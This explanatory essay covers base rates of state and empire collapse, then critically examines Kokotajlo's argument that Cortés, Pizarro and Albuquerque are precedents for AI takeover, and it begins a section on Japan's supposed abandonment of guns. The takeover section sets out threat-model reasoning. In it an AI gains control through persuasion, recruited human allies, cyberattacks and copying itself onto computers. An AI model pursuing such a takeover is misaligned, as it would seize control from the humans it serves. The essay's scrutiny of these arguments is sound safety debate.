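A researcher chooses what to count, such as empires, dynasties or whole civilizations, and gives each one start and end dates. The researcher then divides the number of endings by the total number of years in which an ending could have happened. This gives the hazard rate, the chance that a state still standing at the start of a year will end during it. If ten kingdoms lasted a combined 3,400 years and all ten fell, their average life was 340 years and the hazard rate was about 0.3 percent a year.

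If a state's risk of ending is the same at every age, the chance that it ends within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average lifespan. The chance of ending within 50 years is then about 14 percent if the average is 340 years, and about 20 percent if it is 220 years.

A constant hazard means that an empire which has lasted 500 years is as likely to fall in the coming year as one founded last year. House sparrows die at a constant rate, according to *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, whereas most humans survive into late middle age and then die at a quickly rising rate. Whether states are more like sparrows or humans is one of the main disagreements in this research.

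### The main lists

In 2019 Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published one of the best-known lists of how long civilizations lasted, covering 3000 BC to AD 600. According to P2P Foundation's *Duration of Civilizations*, Kemp defined a civilization as a society with agriculture, several cities, military dominance in its region and a continuous political structure. *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations* reports that the average lifespan was 336 years.

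Some entries fit that definition poorly. Kemp gave the Olmecs of Mesoamerica and the Vedic civilization of South Asia 1,000 years each. But archaeologists don't know whether the Olmecs ever had a single government, and Vedic India contained many separate tribes and kingdoms. One of the shortest entries is China's Qin dynasty, which ruled a united empire for about 15 years before the Han replaced it and adopted much of its system of government. The average therefore mixes long-lived cultures with short-lived regimes. Requiring military dominance also leaves out states that stronger neighbors conquered early, which probably makes the average too long.

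In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires, using dates and sizes that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had collected. Their lifetimes, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant hazard, meaning that an empire's chance of ending in any given year did not depend on its age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found an average of 298 years. Under a constant hazard, the median lifetime of these empires should have been 207 years, and the actual median was 210. The lifetimes did not differ significantly from the constant-hazard curve, although, as Ciliberti points out, that does not prove the curve is right.

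Kemp's more recent averages, in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), come from a larger dataset of more than 300 states. The average lifespan is 326 years for all states but only 155 for "mega-empires", which ruled more than a million square kilometers.

| List | Cases | Average life in years | Chance of ending within 50 years, if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp's 2019 list | Dozens of civilizations | 336 | 14% |
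| Arbesman's list | 41 empires | About 220 | 20% |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | 298 | 15% |
| Kemp, all states | More than 300 states | 326 | 14% |
| Kemp, mega-empires | The largest of these states | 155 | 28% |

Chance explains part of the spread. Even if Arbesman's 41 empires were a random sample, the true average lifespan could be anywhere from about 165 to 305 years, which puts the chance of an empire ending within 50 years between 15 and 26 percent. But the sample was not random, because it included only empires that left enough evidence for Taagepera to date and measure them.

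### Do states age?

The most thorough study of the question, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found that a state's hazard, or risk of ending, is not constant. The team, which included Kemp, used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They analyzed 324 premodern states in the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, which Kemp also used for his book, and compared the results with 291 entries from Seshat, a large databank on past societies. In both datasets the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high, according to an article on the website Resilience.

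States therefore age differently from people. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, another member of the team, says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. The team suggests several things that could weaken a state over two centuries, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity. Their statistics show the pattern but not which of these causes produced it.

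Differences between the lists may explain some of the disagreement with Arbesman and Ciliberti. Ciliberti's list includes regimes that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's breakaway kingdom in Palmyra. A list that omits such regimes, either by choice or because they left few traces, will make young states look safer than they were, so the risk will seem to rise with age even if it did not.

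A hazard that depends on age is also hard for a forecaster to apply, because it is unclear how old the present world is. A forecaster could count from the founding of the United Nations in 1945, the start of industrial society around 1800, or the first state in about 3100 BC. Present civilization is still in the period of rising risk if the count starts in 1945, but has reached the plateau if it starts at either of the earlier dates.

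### What counts as an ending

The researcher's decisions about what ended, and when, affect the result more than the choice of curve. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire as one long-lived state although many dynasties ruled it, but treats each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. China's first emperor took the title in 221 BC and the last abdicated in 1912. Counting that period as a single empire gives one ending in about 2,100 years, while dividing it into ten dynasties gives ten endings and a hazard ten times as high.

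The dispute over whether Rome fell or was transformed also affects the base rate. Suppose the states on a list lasted 340 years on average, but a third of their endings were really transformations, in which most institutions carried on under new rulers. The total number of years at risk stays the same, but only two-thirds of the endings count as collapses, so the average wait for a collapse rises to 510 years. The chance of a collapse within 50 years falls from 14 percent to about 9 percent.

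Kemp writes that most states did not end in societal collapse, which he defines as a rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. If fewer than half of those endings were collapses, his average state lifespan of 326 years implies that a state has less than about a 7 percent chance of collapsing in 50 years.

Even a real collapse need not be a catastrophe for most of the people who live through it. Kemp reports that a decade after Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 percent and infant mortality by 24 percent, and most measures of welfare had improved relative to neighboring countries. He similarly argues that ordinary Egyptians' tombs became richer after the Old Kingdom's pharaohs lost power, though the elite wrote of famine and cannibalism. Other collapses killed many people, so a list of fallen states mixes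 disasters with collapses that left most people better off, in unknown proportions.

Mistakes about dates usually matter less. If every empire on Ciliberti's list had existed for 50 years before anyone recorded it, the average lifespan would rise from 298 to 348 years, and an empire's chance of ending within 50 years would fall only from 15 to 13 percent.

The choice of period matters more. Stephen Riggins, a retired professor, reports in *Goliath's Curse* (Peace Magazine, 2026), his review of Kemp's book, that 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, 35 of them violently. At that rate, a state has about a 7 percent chance of disappearing in 50 years, half the figure from the premodern lists. If the 202 include states founded after 1816, those states had less time in which to disappear, so the true rate is somewhat higher.

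### How missing evidence can decide a result

Large historical datasets contain many gaps, and a decision about how to fill them can by itself produce a finding. In the best-known example, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues concluded in a 2019 Nature paper that belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another, appeared only after societies had grown to around a million people. They used the Seshat dataset, with records covering 414 societies in 30 regions, according to LSE's *a fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*.

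Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, then examined the code behind the original paper. The databank marked belief in moralizing gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 percent. The code turned all of these into known absences, which the original paper did not mention. Most of the gaps came from small societies without writing, so the method made it look as though small societies lacked moralizing gods. In Hawaii, for instance, moralizing gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although Polynesian evidence suggests that the belief was much older.

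Beheim and colleagues handled the missing data in three standard ways. They dropped the unknown cases, filled them in by drawing from the known ones, or treated presence and absence as equally likely. In all three analyses, moralizing gods became probable in much smaller and simpler societies. Whitehouse's team had also found that societies grew in complexity faster before the gods appeared than afterward. That result reversed when Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest unit of time in the data.

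Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper but kept its conclusion. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* corrected the errors, expanded the databank and reported that the main findings had not changed significantly. The critics' methods also have a weakness, because scribes often wrote about the gods people believed in but rarely recorded the absence of a particular kind of god. Across the 12 regions in the main test, the databank had only one known absence before the first known presence, so dropping the unknown cases leaves almost only records of belief. The retraction shows that the original data could not support the original claim, but it does not settle whether big gods or complex societies came first.

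This dispute does not affect the dates that Scheffer and colleagues took from Seshat, which are a different kind of entry. But research on collapse has similar gaps. Kemp notes that people who leave a city for the countryside leave fewer traces, so archaeologists often can't tell whether they died or moved. Suppose that of 100 states, 40 clearly collapsed, 20 clearly did not, and the evidence for the other 40 is unclear. If the states lasted 340 years on average, coding the unclear cases as collapses gives an 11 percent chance of collapse in 50 years. Coding them as peaceful changes gives 6 percent, and dropping them gives 9 percent. Without more evidence, the estimate should be given as a range from 6 to 11 percent.

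### Why these figures are not probabilities of extinction

These lists all record the end of governments, empires or cultures. In every case people elsewhere survived, and the state's own people and their customs often did too. No such list could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

The figures also apply to one state at a time. Kemp counts 205 states in the world today. If each had a 14 percent chance of ending within 50 years, we would expect about 29 of them to end in that time. But if their fates were independent, the chance of all of them ending together would be practically zero, not 14 percent. The risk of a global collapse depends on how strongly one state's fall raises the risk for the others, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a list of separate lifespans. Bostrom also observes that every past collapse was local, so the records include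 no case of a collapse spreading worldwide.

According to Peace Magazine, Kemp puts the chance of global collapse before 2100 at between 20 and 50 percent. His average lifespans for past states give similar percentages, but for the end of a single state or mega-empire, which usually happens without a societal collapse. An average of 326 years gives a state a 21 percent chance of ending within 75 years, and an average of 155 years gives a mega-empire a 38 percent chance. Because these are chances of a different event, they are not evidence for his estimate, which has to rest on his judgment of present dangers.

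Readers can easily lose these distinctions. The encyclopedia entry *Goliath's Curse* lists a New York Times review with the headline "Are We Headed for Apocalypse? This Book Says It's a 1-in-3 Chance". The headline gives a single number near the middle of a wide range and uses the word "apocalypse" for a collapse.

### What Kemp says about AI

Kemp makes little use of lifespans when he writes about AI. He finds it strange that the heads of the main AI companies signed the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures warned of human extinction. He places AI among the "more hypothetical" technological threats, alongside engineered diseases. He considers building controllable AI systems useful, but short-sighted if companies and countries continue the rivalries that lead to arms races.

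Kemp also uses history to explain why AI might concentrate power. He argues that early rulers depended on "lootable" resources such as grain, which they could easily seize and store. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) quotes Kemp calling data a new lootable resource, which intelligence agencies collect for surveillance and companies collect to train AI systems.

This is a mechanism case, so it holds only if grain worked as Kemp says and data works the same way. The second condition looks doubtful, because a company can copy a person's data without depriving them of it, whereas a ruler who seizes a farmer's grain leaves the farmer hungry. The comparison might work better for the chips and data centers that AI companies need, because a government or company can own them and deny them to others.

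Historians have praised Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* more than they have tested it. On Penguin's page for the book, the historian Walter Scheidel calls it the book on societal collapse he had always hoped someone would write, and Eric Cline, who wrote about the end of the Bronze Age, also recommends it. But publishers collect such comments to sell books. In *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2026) summarizes the causes of collapse Kemp finds across many empires, including overreach, inequality, corruption and environmental damage.

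Press reviews were more mixed. The Irish Times' review, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), called the book "powerful if uneven". Another review, excerpted in Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse*, says Kemp concedes that the first part contains a lot of educated guesswork. It adds that his thesis later "begins to fray badly". Riggins admired the history but thought the chapters on the future were the weakest, possibly because past collapses are a poor guide to the future. He also thought Kemp exaggerated the harm done by inequality. That criticism matters for AI because Kemp's case that powerful institutions undermine themselves depends on inequality as a cause.

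### Do societies end slowly?

Some people find the history of collapse reassuring because many societies fell slowly. The western Roman Empire broke up over several generations. Cahokia, a Native American city near today's St. Louis, lost half its population in about fifty years and took more than another century to empty. People had time to move, change how they farmed or find new rulers. If future collapses are similar, they will be painful, but most people will have time to adapt.

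Not all past collapses were slow, however. Kemp writes that China's Han dynasty ended within five years of a small popular uprising. If he means the Yellow Turban revolt of 184, a warlord seized the capital five years later, but the last Han emperor kept the title until 220. The collapse therefore took either five or thirty-six years, depending on which event marks its end.

Ciliberti found that empires which lasted less than three centuries typically grew, leveled off and then ended without shrinking first, while longer-lived ones shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives. He infers that the shorter-lived empires fell suddenly. But he measured size by counting the modern countries that an empire covered, so an empire could lose half a country without any change in the data.

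A stronger objection is that modern weapons make past speeds a poor guide. Nuclear missiles can cross an ocean in about half an hour and destroy a city in seconds, which no ancient army could do. People who worry about AI add that a system far more capable than humans could act before governments understood what was happening. Slow disasters are also the ones people are most likely to survive, so the usual speed of past collapses is weak evidence about the rare event that could kill everyone. Kemp agrees that the danger has grown. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) introduced an essay in which he argued that collapse was often less terrible than its reputation suggests but has a "dark future".

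Anyone who accepts this objection also has to give up the 14 percent. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* allows researchers to group civilizations from different periods if their conditions were fairly similar, for example in how they obtained energy. By Kemp's figures, world energy consumption has risen tenfold in the last 200 years. If the modern world is too different for Rome's slow decline to be reassuring, it is also too different for Rome's lifespan to supply a starting probability to which a forecaster could add the risk from AI.

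Kemp defends the comparison. He calls the modern world "simply an intensification of the past", because it still relies on states, cities and three staple grains, and because human psychology has not changed. Riggins objects that Kemp contradicts this elsewhere in the book. Scheffer makes a more modest claim in a University of Exeter news release, saying that the mechanisms that destabilized past societies, such as scarcity and perceived unfairness, remain relevant. That could be true even if the old rates of collapse no longer apply. For example, inequality might weaken a modern state over two centuries, much as it may have weakened ancient ones, and then a war fought with modern weapons could destroy it in a day.

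## What does the Spanish conquest of the Americas show about AI takeover?

Lists of fallen states show roughly how often states end, but not how a small group could bring one down. That question matters for AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Skeptics point out that such a system would start in a laboratory with no army, territory or money of its own. To overpower everyone else, it would seem to need technology far beyond anything humans have.

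Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, answers this objection with three conquests of the early 1500s, in which small European forces defeated much larger societies without any such technology. He wrote the essay after reading Wikipedia articles, warned that he was not a historian, and asked better-informed readers to correct him.

### Kokotajlo's argument

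Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage, ruled through him for a time, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The people of the capital then rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. Cortés returned in 1521 with a huge army of native allies and took the city.

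Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor Atahualpa, held him captive and gave orders through him. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. His enemies also had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its enemies'. He thinks it can do this with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place it is invading, and rivalries in its own ranks. He infers that a small AI might take over "in mildly favorable circumstances" without inventing any new weapon, and that better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion might be enough.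 He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

He says only that this is "occasionally" possible, so the argument is mainly an existence proof. But it also depends on why the Spaniards won. If they won because of something an AI would lack, their victory is poor evidence about AI.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of Old World diseases, above all smallpox. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. If Barnett is right, people worried about AI should study whether it could create a pandemic, a different danger from the one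 Kokotajlo described.

Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from an epidemic. He also argued that even a 90 percent loss of population would not change much, because a force that could overcome a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could still overcome one 1,000 times its size without it. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down and it may stop functioning altogether. Kokotajlo then added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading what he called "three giant history books".

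The 90 percent figure is too high for the years of the war. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) estimate that the first smallpox epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people, and that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576, long after Tenochtitlan fell, killed another 7 to 17 million. The severity of the first epidemic is also disputed. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, discusses the historian Francis Brooks's claim that it was only "a mild attack of smallpox", while *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, calls smallpox the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory.

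Smallpox may help explain why Tenochtitlan fell, since it killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the defenders before the siege began, though it also killed many of Cortés's allies. The disease reached the city in the autumn of 1520, after its people had expelled the Spaniards, so it cannot explain how Cortés first got in or won his first allies.

Peru looks like a better case for Barnett. In the usual account, smallpox spread south ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and his sons then fought over the throne. But McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, question whether smallpox killed him. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports the first direct DNA evidence that the Spanish brought smallpox to the Incas, but the date of the first major outbreak remains unknown. If smallpox came after Pizarro, he may simply have arrived during a war of succession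 that the disease hadn't caused. That would support Kokotajlo's argument that civil wars are common enough for an invader to find one.

Conquest may also have caused some of the deaths. The historian David S. Jones objects to the claim that Native Americans had "no immunity" because it lumps together inherited resistance, antibodies from childhood infections, and immune systems weakened by hunger and exhaustion. Colonial rule could have weakened people's immune systems in this way, so the vast number of later deaths is weak evidence that disease made the conquest possible.

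Kokotajlo's change of mind is less well supported than his mention of three books suggests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he recorded his expectations before reading. He was 80 percent confident that the reading would convince him Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the disease. It did, mainly because Cortés had "ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived", a claim that specialists now doubt. Writing down predictions first was good practice, but Kokotajlo also judged the results himself, and his source on Cortés and Pizarro was William Prescott, a historian of the 1840s.

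### Did Cortés rule through Moctezuma?

The main source for Cortés's rule is Cortés himself, who wrote to the Spanish king that Moctezuma submitted to Spain almost at once, and that he arrested Moctezuma a week later and governed through him for over five months. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds this hard to believe. About 500 Spaniards were living among a quarter of a million people, who fed them and could watch everything they did. During those months Cortés made no effort to tell anyone elsewhere about his triumph, although he had men who could build ships.

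Cortés also had a legal reason to invent the story. The king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed Moctezuma to have submitted before his people fought back, which would make their resistance count as rebellion. Townsend, who draws on Brooks's work, thinks Cortés actually seized Moctezuma in about April 1520, when a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés landed on the coast. If so, Cortés had spent the winter as Moctezuma's guest.

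This removes Kokotajlo's main reason for playing down disease in Mexico, but his conclusion could still be right. Townsend doesn't think disease decided the war either, because it weakened both sides.

Townsend mainly disputes the story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first people to print it, in 1552. Cortés never made the claim. Townsend finds no good evidence that anyone before the conquest told of the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east. The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. Kokotajlo rejected the story in 2020, so Townsend's criticism does not weaken his argument.

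### Who defeated the Aztecs?

By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, so the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1. Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall give lower numbers in their chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), with at least 24,000 allies and some 500 Spaniards, or at least 48 to 1. Nobody has an exact count, because records often list only captains, each of whom might have led 200 or 400 men. On either estimate, at least about 98 percent of the army was native.

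Kokotajlo puts the number of defenders at 80,000 to 300,000, so the two armies may have been about the same size once the Spaniards' Indigenous allies are included. The enormous mismatch that made the conquest so surprising appears only if those allies are left out.

Historians have moved away from that way of counting. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquest and calls the old question of how a few Spaniards beat great empires "misleading". The best known of the eight is Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003. The Publishers Weekly review summarizes the book's view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". But a reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004) thought that Restall sometimes attacked straw men and that earlier historians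 had already debunked many of the myths.

The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its warriors fought Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that they probably expected Spain to act as powerful states in the region usually did, demanding tribute but leaving local rulers, religion and trade alone. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to foresee that Spain would try to govern its new subjects directly.

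Townsend puts more weight on fear. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, before their leaders asked for peace. Both explanations can be true, though Townsend relies here on Cortés's letters, which she distrusts when they describe Moctezuma.

The Spaniards remain major participants in the revised history because they, not their allies, ended up ruling. When a commenter told Kokotajlo that the Spanish hadn't really conquered these societies, he replied that by the same standard Alexander the Great never conquered Persia. That seems fair. The puzzle is how a small group came to lead a large coalition and then outlasted its partners.

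### How long did the conquest take?

The conquest took much longer than the "few years" in Kokotajlo's summary. Tenochtitlan fell after about two years, but the last independent Inca stronghold held out until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Restall calls the belief that the conquest ended quickly the "myth of completion". The Kaqchikel Maya in Guatemala first joined the Spaniards, then rebelled against them, and rebelled again between 1533 and 1535.

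Kokotajlo reasonably replies that the important date is when the conquered lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if full control takes another century. In Peru, that may have happened when Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who had turned on the Spaniards, failed to retake Cuzco in 1536 and 1537. That was about five years after the invasion began, which is still very fast. But historians can identify such a date only with hindsight, and it varied greatly from place to place. Central Mexico had little chance after 1521, while some Maya kingdoms stayed independent for more than another century and a half.

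### Testing the four lessons

Kokotajlo's claim about resources holds only in a weaker form, because Cortés started with very little but ships kept bringing him more. Townsend counts seven ships that arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, with men, horses and weapons. In April 1521, Cortés counted about 900 Spaniards. He had landed with about 500, and several hundred Europeans died in the flight from Tenochtitlan, so most of the 900 must have come later. Kokotajlo mentions reinforcements but says the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". An AI would have no home country to send reinforcements. It might be able to copy itself instead, but it would need to get enough computers to run the copies.

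His most disputed claim is that modest advantages were enough. Restall attributes the Spanish conquests mostly to disease, native disunity and metal weapons. Townsend thinks the technological gap was so large that the Spaniards, or some later expedition, were bound to win. Cortés reported fighting for several weeks in one campaign before he lost a single Spaniard. Alan Covey, whose history of the Inca conquest Dyck reviews, gives technology less weight and notes that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. If Townsend is right, the conquests are bad examples of winning with a modest advantage.

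Kokotajlo tries to separate technology from cunning by imagining that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico. But they would also have lacked the ships that brought Cortés more men and supplies, which Townsend considers the most important technology. Their failure would therefore not show that Cortés won through cunning.

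The evidence that the Spanish had superior cunning is weak. Kokotajlo predicted that the Aztecs had been worse at diplomacy, but even after reading Prescott he marked this prediction "unclear". Experience explains more, at least in Peru. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before his expedition, while the Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro through their defenses, and Atahualpa's attendants came unarmed to meet him.

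Cortés also knew more about Mexico than the phrase "very little data" suggests. Spanish ships had explored its coast in 1517 and 1518, and he soon found interpreters. Moctezuma had the coast watched and sent painters to record the number of men, horses and ships, but he knew nothing about Spain or what Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. The conquest shows that an invader can learn quickly, but the argument about AI hardly depends on this. Today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone uses them, so they would start with far more knowledge of their opponents than Cortés had.

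Kokotajlo's point about disunity holds up best. Spaniards fought each other in Mexico and Peru and still won, but their quarrels nearly ruined them. Townsend thinks the split between Cortés and the force that came to arrest him encouraged the people of Tenochtitlan to revolt. The rivals also fought mostly over who would get the rewards of conquest, not over whether it should happen. Competing AIs would be in a similar position only if none of them preferred to side with humans.

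### Did he choose only the winners?

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking. He answers that three such conquerors from one small region and period can't be a coincidence. He also says he had never heard of Albuquerque before the morning he started the essay. After thinking about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be similar stories, and he found Albuquerque's after about twenty minutes of searching.

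The prediction is weaker evidence than it seems because he was searching for successes. This is selection on the outcome, as with Suleyman and Bhaskar's list of technologies. If 50 expeditions each had a one in ten chance of a spectacular victory, the chance of at least three victories would be about 89 percent, even though nine in ten expeditions would fail on average.

Albuquerque also fits the argument less well than the other two. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as cases of "non-state entities conquering states", but from 1509 Albuquerque was the governor of Portuguese India, carrying out a royal plan. Kokotajlo says he completed that plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year and gained lasting control of Hormuz only in 1515. Barnett objected that he mostly took ports, not whole civilizations. It is much less surprising for a state's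 navy to seize harbors than for a few adventurers to overthrow an empire. The poor fit matters because Albuquerque is the only one of the three who had no help from disease.

At a talk in June 2020, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed. He guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or something similar. With Cortés and Pizarro as the two successes, his guess implies a success rate of 14 to 25 percent. In the essay, he had denied that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes.

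Several failures are especially informative because experienced men led them.

| Leader and target | Dates | Earlier experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida | 1527–36 | Helped conquer Cuba; lost to Cortés in 1520 | About 300 men marched inland; four survived |
| Francisco de Montejo, Yucatán | 1527–35 | Served under Cortés | Withdrew; his son founded a lasting colony in the 1540s |
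| Pedro de Alvarado, northern Inca empire | 1534–35 | One of Cortés's captains | Lost many people crossing the Andes and found other Spaniards already there |
| Hernando de Soto, southeastern North America | 1539–43 | Was with Pizarro at Atahualpa's capture | About half of more than 600 men survived; no colony |
| Francisco Barreto, Mutapa kingdom in southern Africa | 1569–75 | Former governor of Portuguese India | About 1,000 men set out; most died, many of disease |

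These men had much the same weapons as Cortés and Pizarro, and often better information. Their failures are evidence against the idea that experience and a modest technical lead are usually enough to win. Barreto's failure also supports Barnett's argument, since disease in southern Africa worked against the Europeans. In a review, Dyck adds the example of the Welsers, a German banking family that ruled Venezuela only from 1528 to 1556.

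Some failed ventures don't belong in the count. The New York Review of Books describes a Spanish settlement in Virginia, founded in 1570, where a rebellion killed all but one of the Europeans. Because it was a religious mission, its end is weak evidence about how an invading army would fare. Alvarado's case is ambiguous too, because he lost the race to other Spaniards.

Kokotajlo's best defense is that most of the failed expeditions never found a great empire to seize. Spaniards attacked two such empires in the Americas and conquered both. A large, centralized empire may have been easier to take over than many small states, because it had one ruler to capture and many resentful subjects to recruit. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés.

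### Later versions of the argument

In the talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies from it and uses them in the next. He also compared the ruler people choose to obey to a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to. This version fits the research on native allies much better than the image of a tiny force beating an empire does. It also shifts the uncertainty to whether enough people would help an AI, knowingly or not.

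James Miller's catalogue of precedents also includes Cortés. In an earlier essay about competing conquerors, Miller argued that Cortés attacked before he was strong enough to be sure of winning because he feared another European would get there first. AI systems with rivals might attack early too, in which case humans could defeat the first attempt. Cortés had another reason to hurry, since he was defying the governor of Cuba and needed a success to save himself. The point about rivals is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on how many people smallpox killed. Miller's claim that Cortés exploited local myths and prophecies is weaker, because Townsend's work undermines the best-known example.

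Miller and Kokotajlo also draw different lessons from the fate of Spain's allies. Miller says Spain gave them substantial long-term benefits, and suggests that AIs might protect their reputations by keeping promises to humans. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Tlaxcala's history partly supports both views, because it kept partial self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century but lost its independence. Other allies did worse. The leaders of Xochimilco, a town near Tenochtitlan, told the king that more than 1,100 of their warriors had joined later Spanish campaigns and none had returned.

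## Have societies ever given up or banned a powerful technology?

If a capable AI system might take over, one response is not to build it. People disagree about whether such restraint is possible, and both sides cite history. Suleyman and Bhaskar think containment has nearly always failed, citing an Ottoman ban on printing as one example. Jeffrey Heninger uses other cases to argue the opposite in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He responds to writers such as Matthew Barnett, who thinks an indefinite pause on AI would probably need a worldwide police state. Heninger argues that ordinary regulation has held back single industries for decades while the rest of society carried on.

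Both sides need real cases of technological restraint, meaning a decision to delay, abandon or not build a technology that people thought feasible and useful. A case can fail to meet that definition because nobody made the decision, or because the technology didn't work or wasn't worth having. There is doubt about whether anyone made such a decision in two of the most famous examples, Japan's abandonment of guns and the Ottoman ban on printing.

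### Did Japan give up guns?

In the traditional account, Portuguese travelers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan was in a long civil war, and its armies were soon using thousands of guns. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600 and ruled until the 1860s through a military government, the shogunate.

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese gave up guns almost entirely for more than 200 years after 1637. He attributed much of this to the pride of the samurai, the warrior class, who valued swordsmanship and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained fighter. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the story appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The newsletter writer lupusyonderboy explicitly compares the case to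 nuclear disarmament in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Tokugawa Japan had cut itself off from most of the world, so disarming its warring houses looks a little like disarming the world's great powers.

Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's claim since the 1980s, largely because village records are full of guns. Enomoto collects some of their counts.

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
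|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, main areas | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto domain, main areas | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 |

Matsumoto's warriors had only 200 guns in 1687, while its peasants had at least five times as many. Perrin's starting date is also questionable. In 1637 thousands of peasants in southwestern Japan rose against their lords. After the shogunate's army crushed the revolt, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his replacement returned them in 1639.

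Part of the confusion comes from assuming that officials fully enforced the laws. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered peasants to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. But his officials cared mostly about swords, because carrying one marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to drive boar and deer away from their crops. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009) describes these guns mainly as farm tools.

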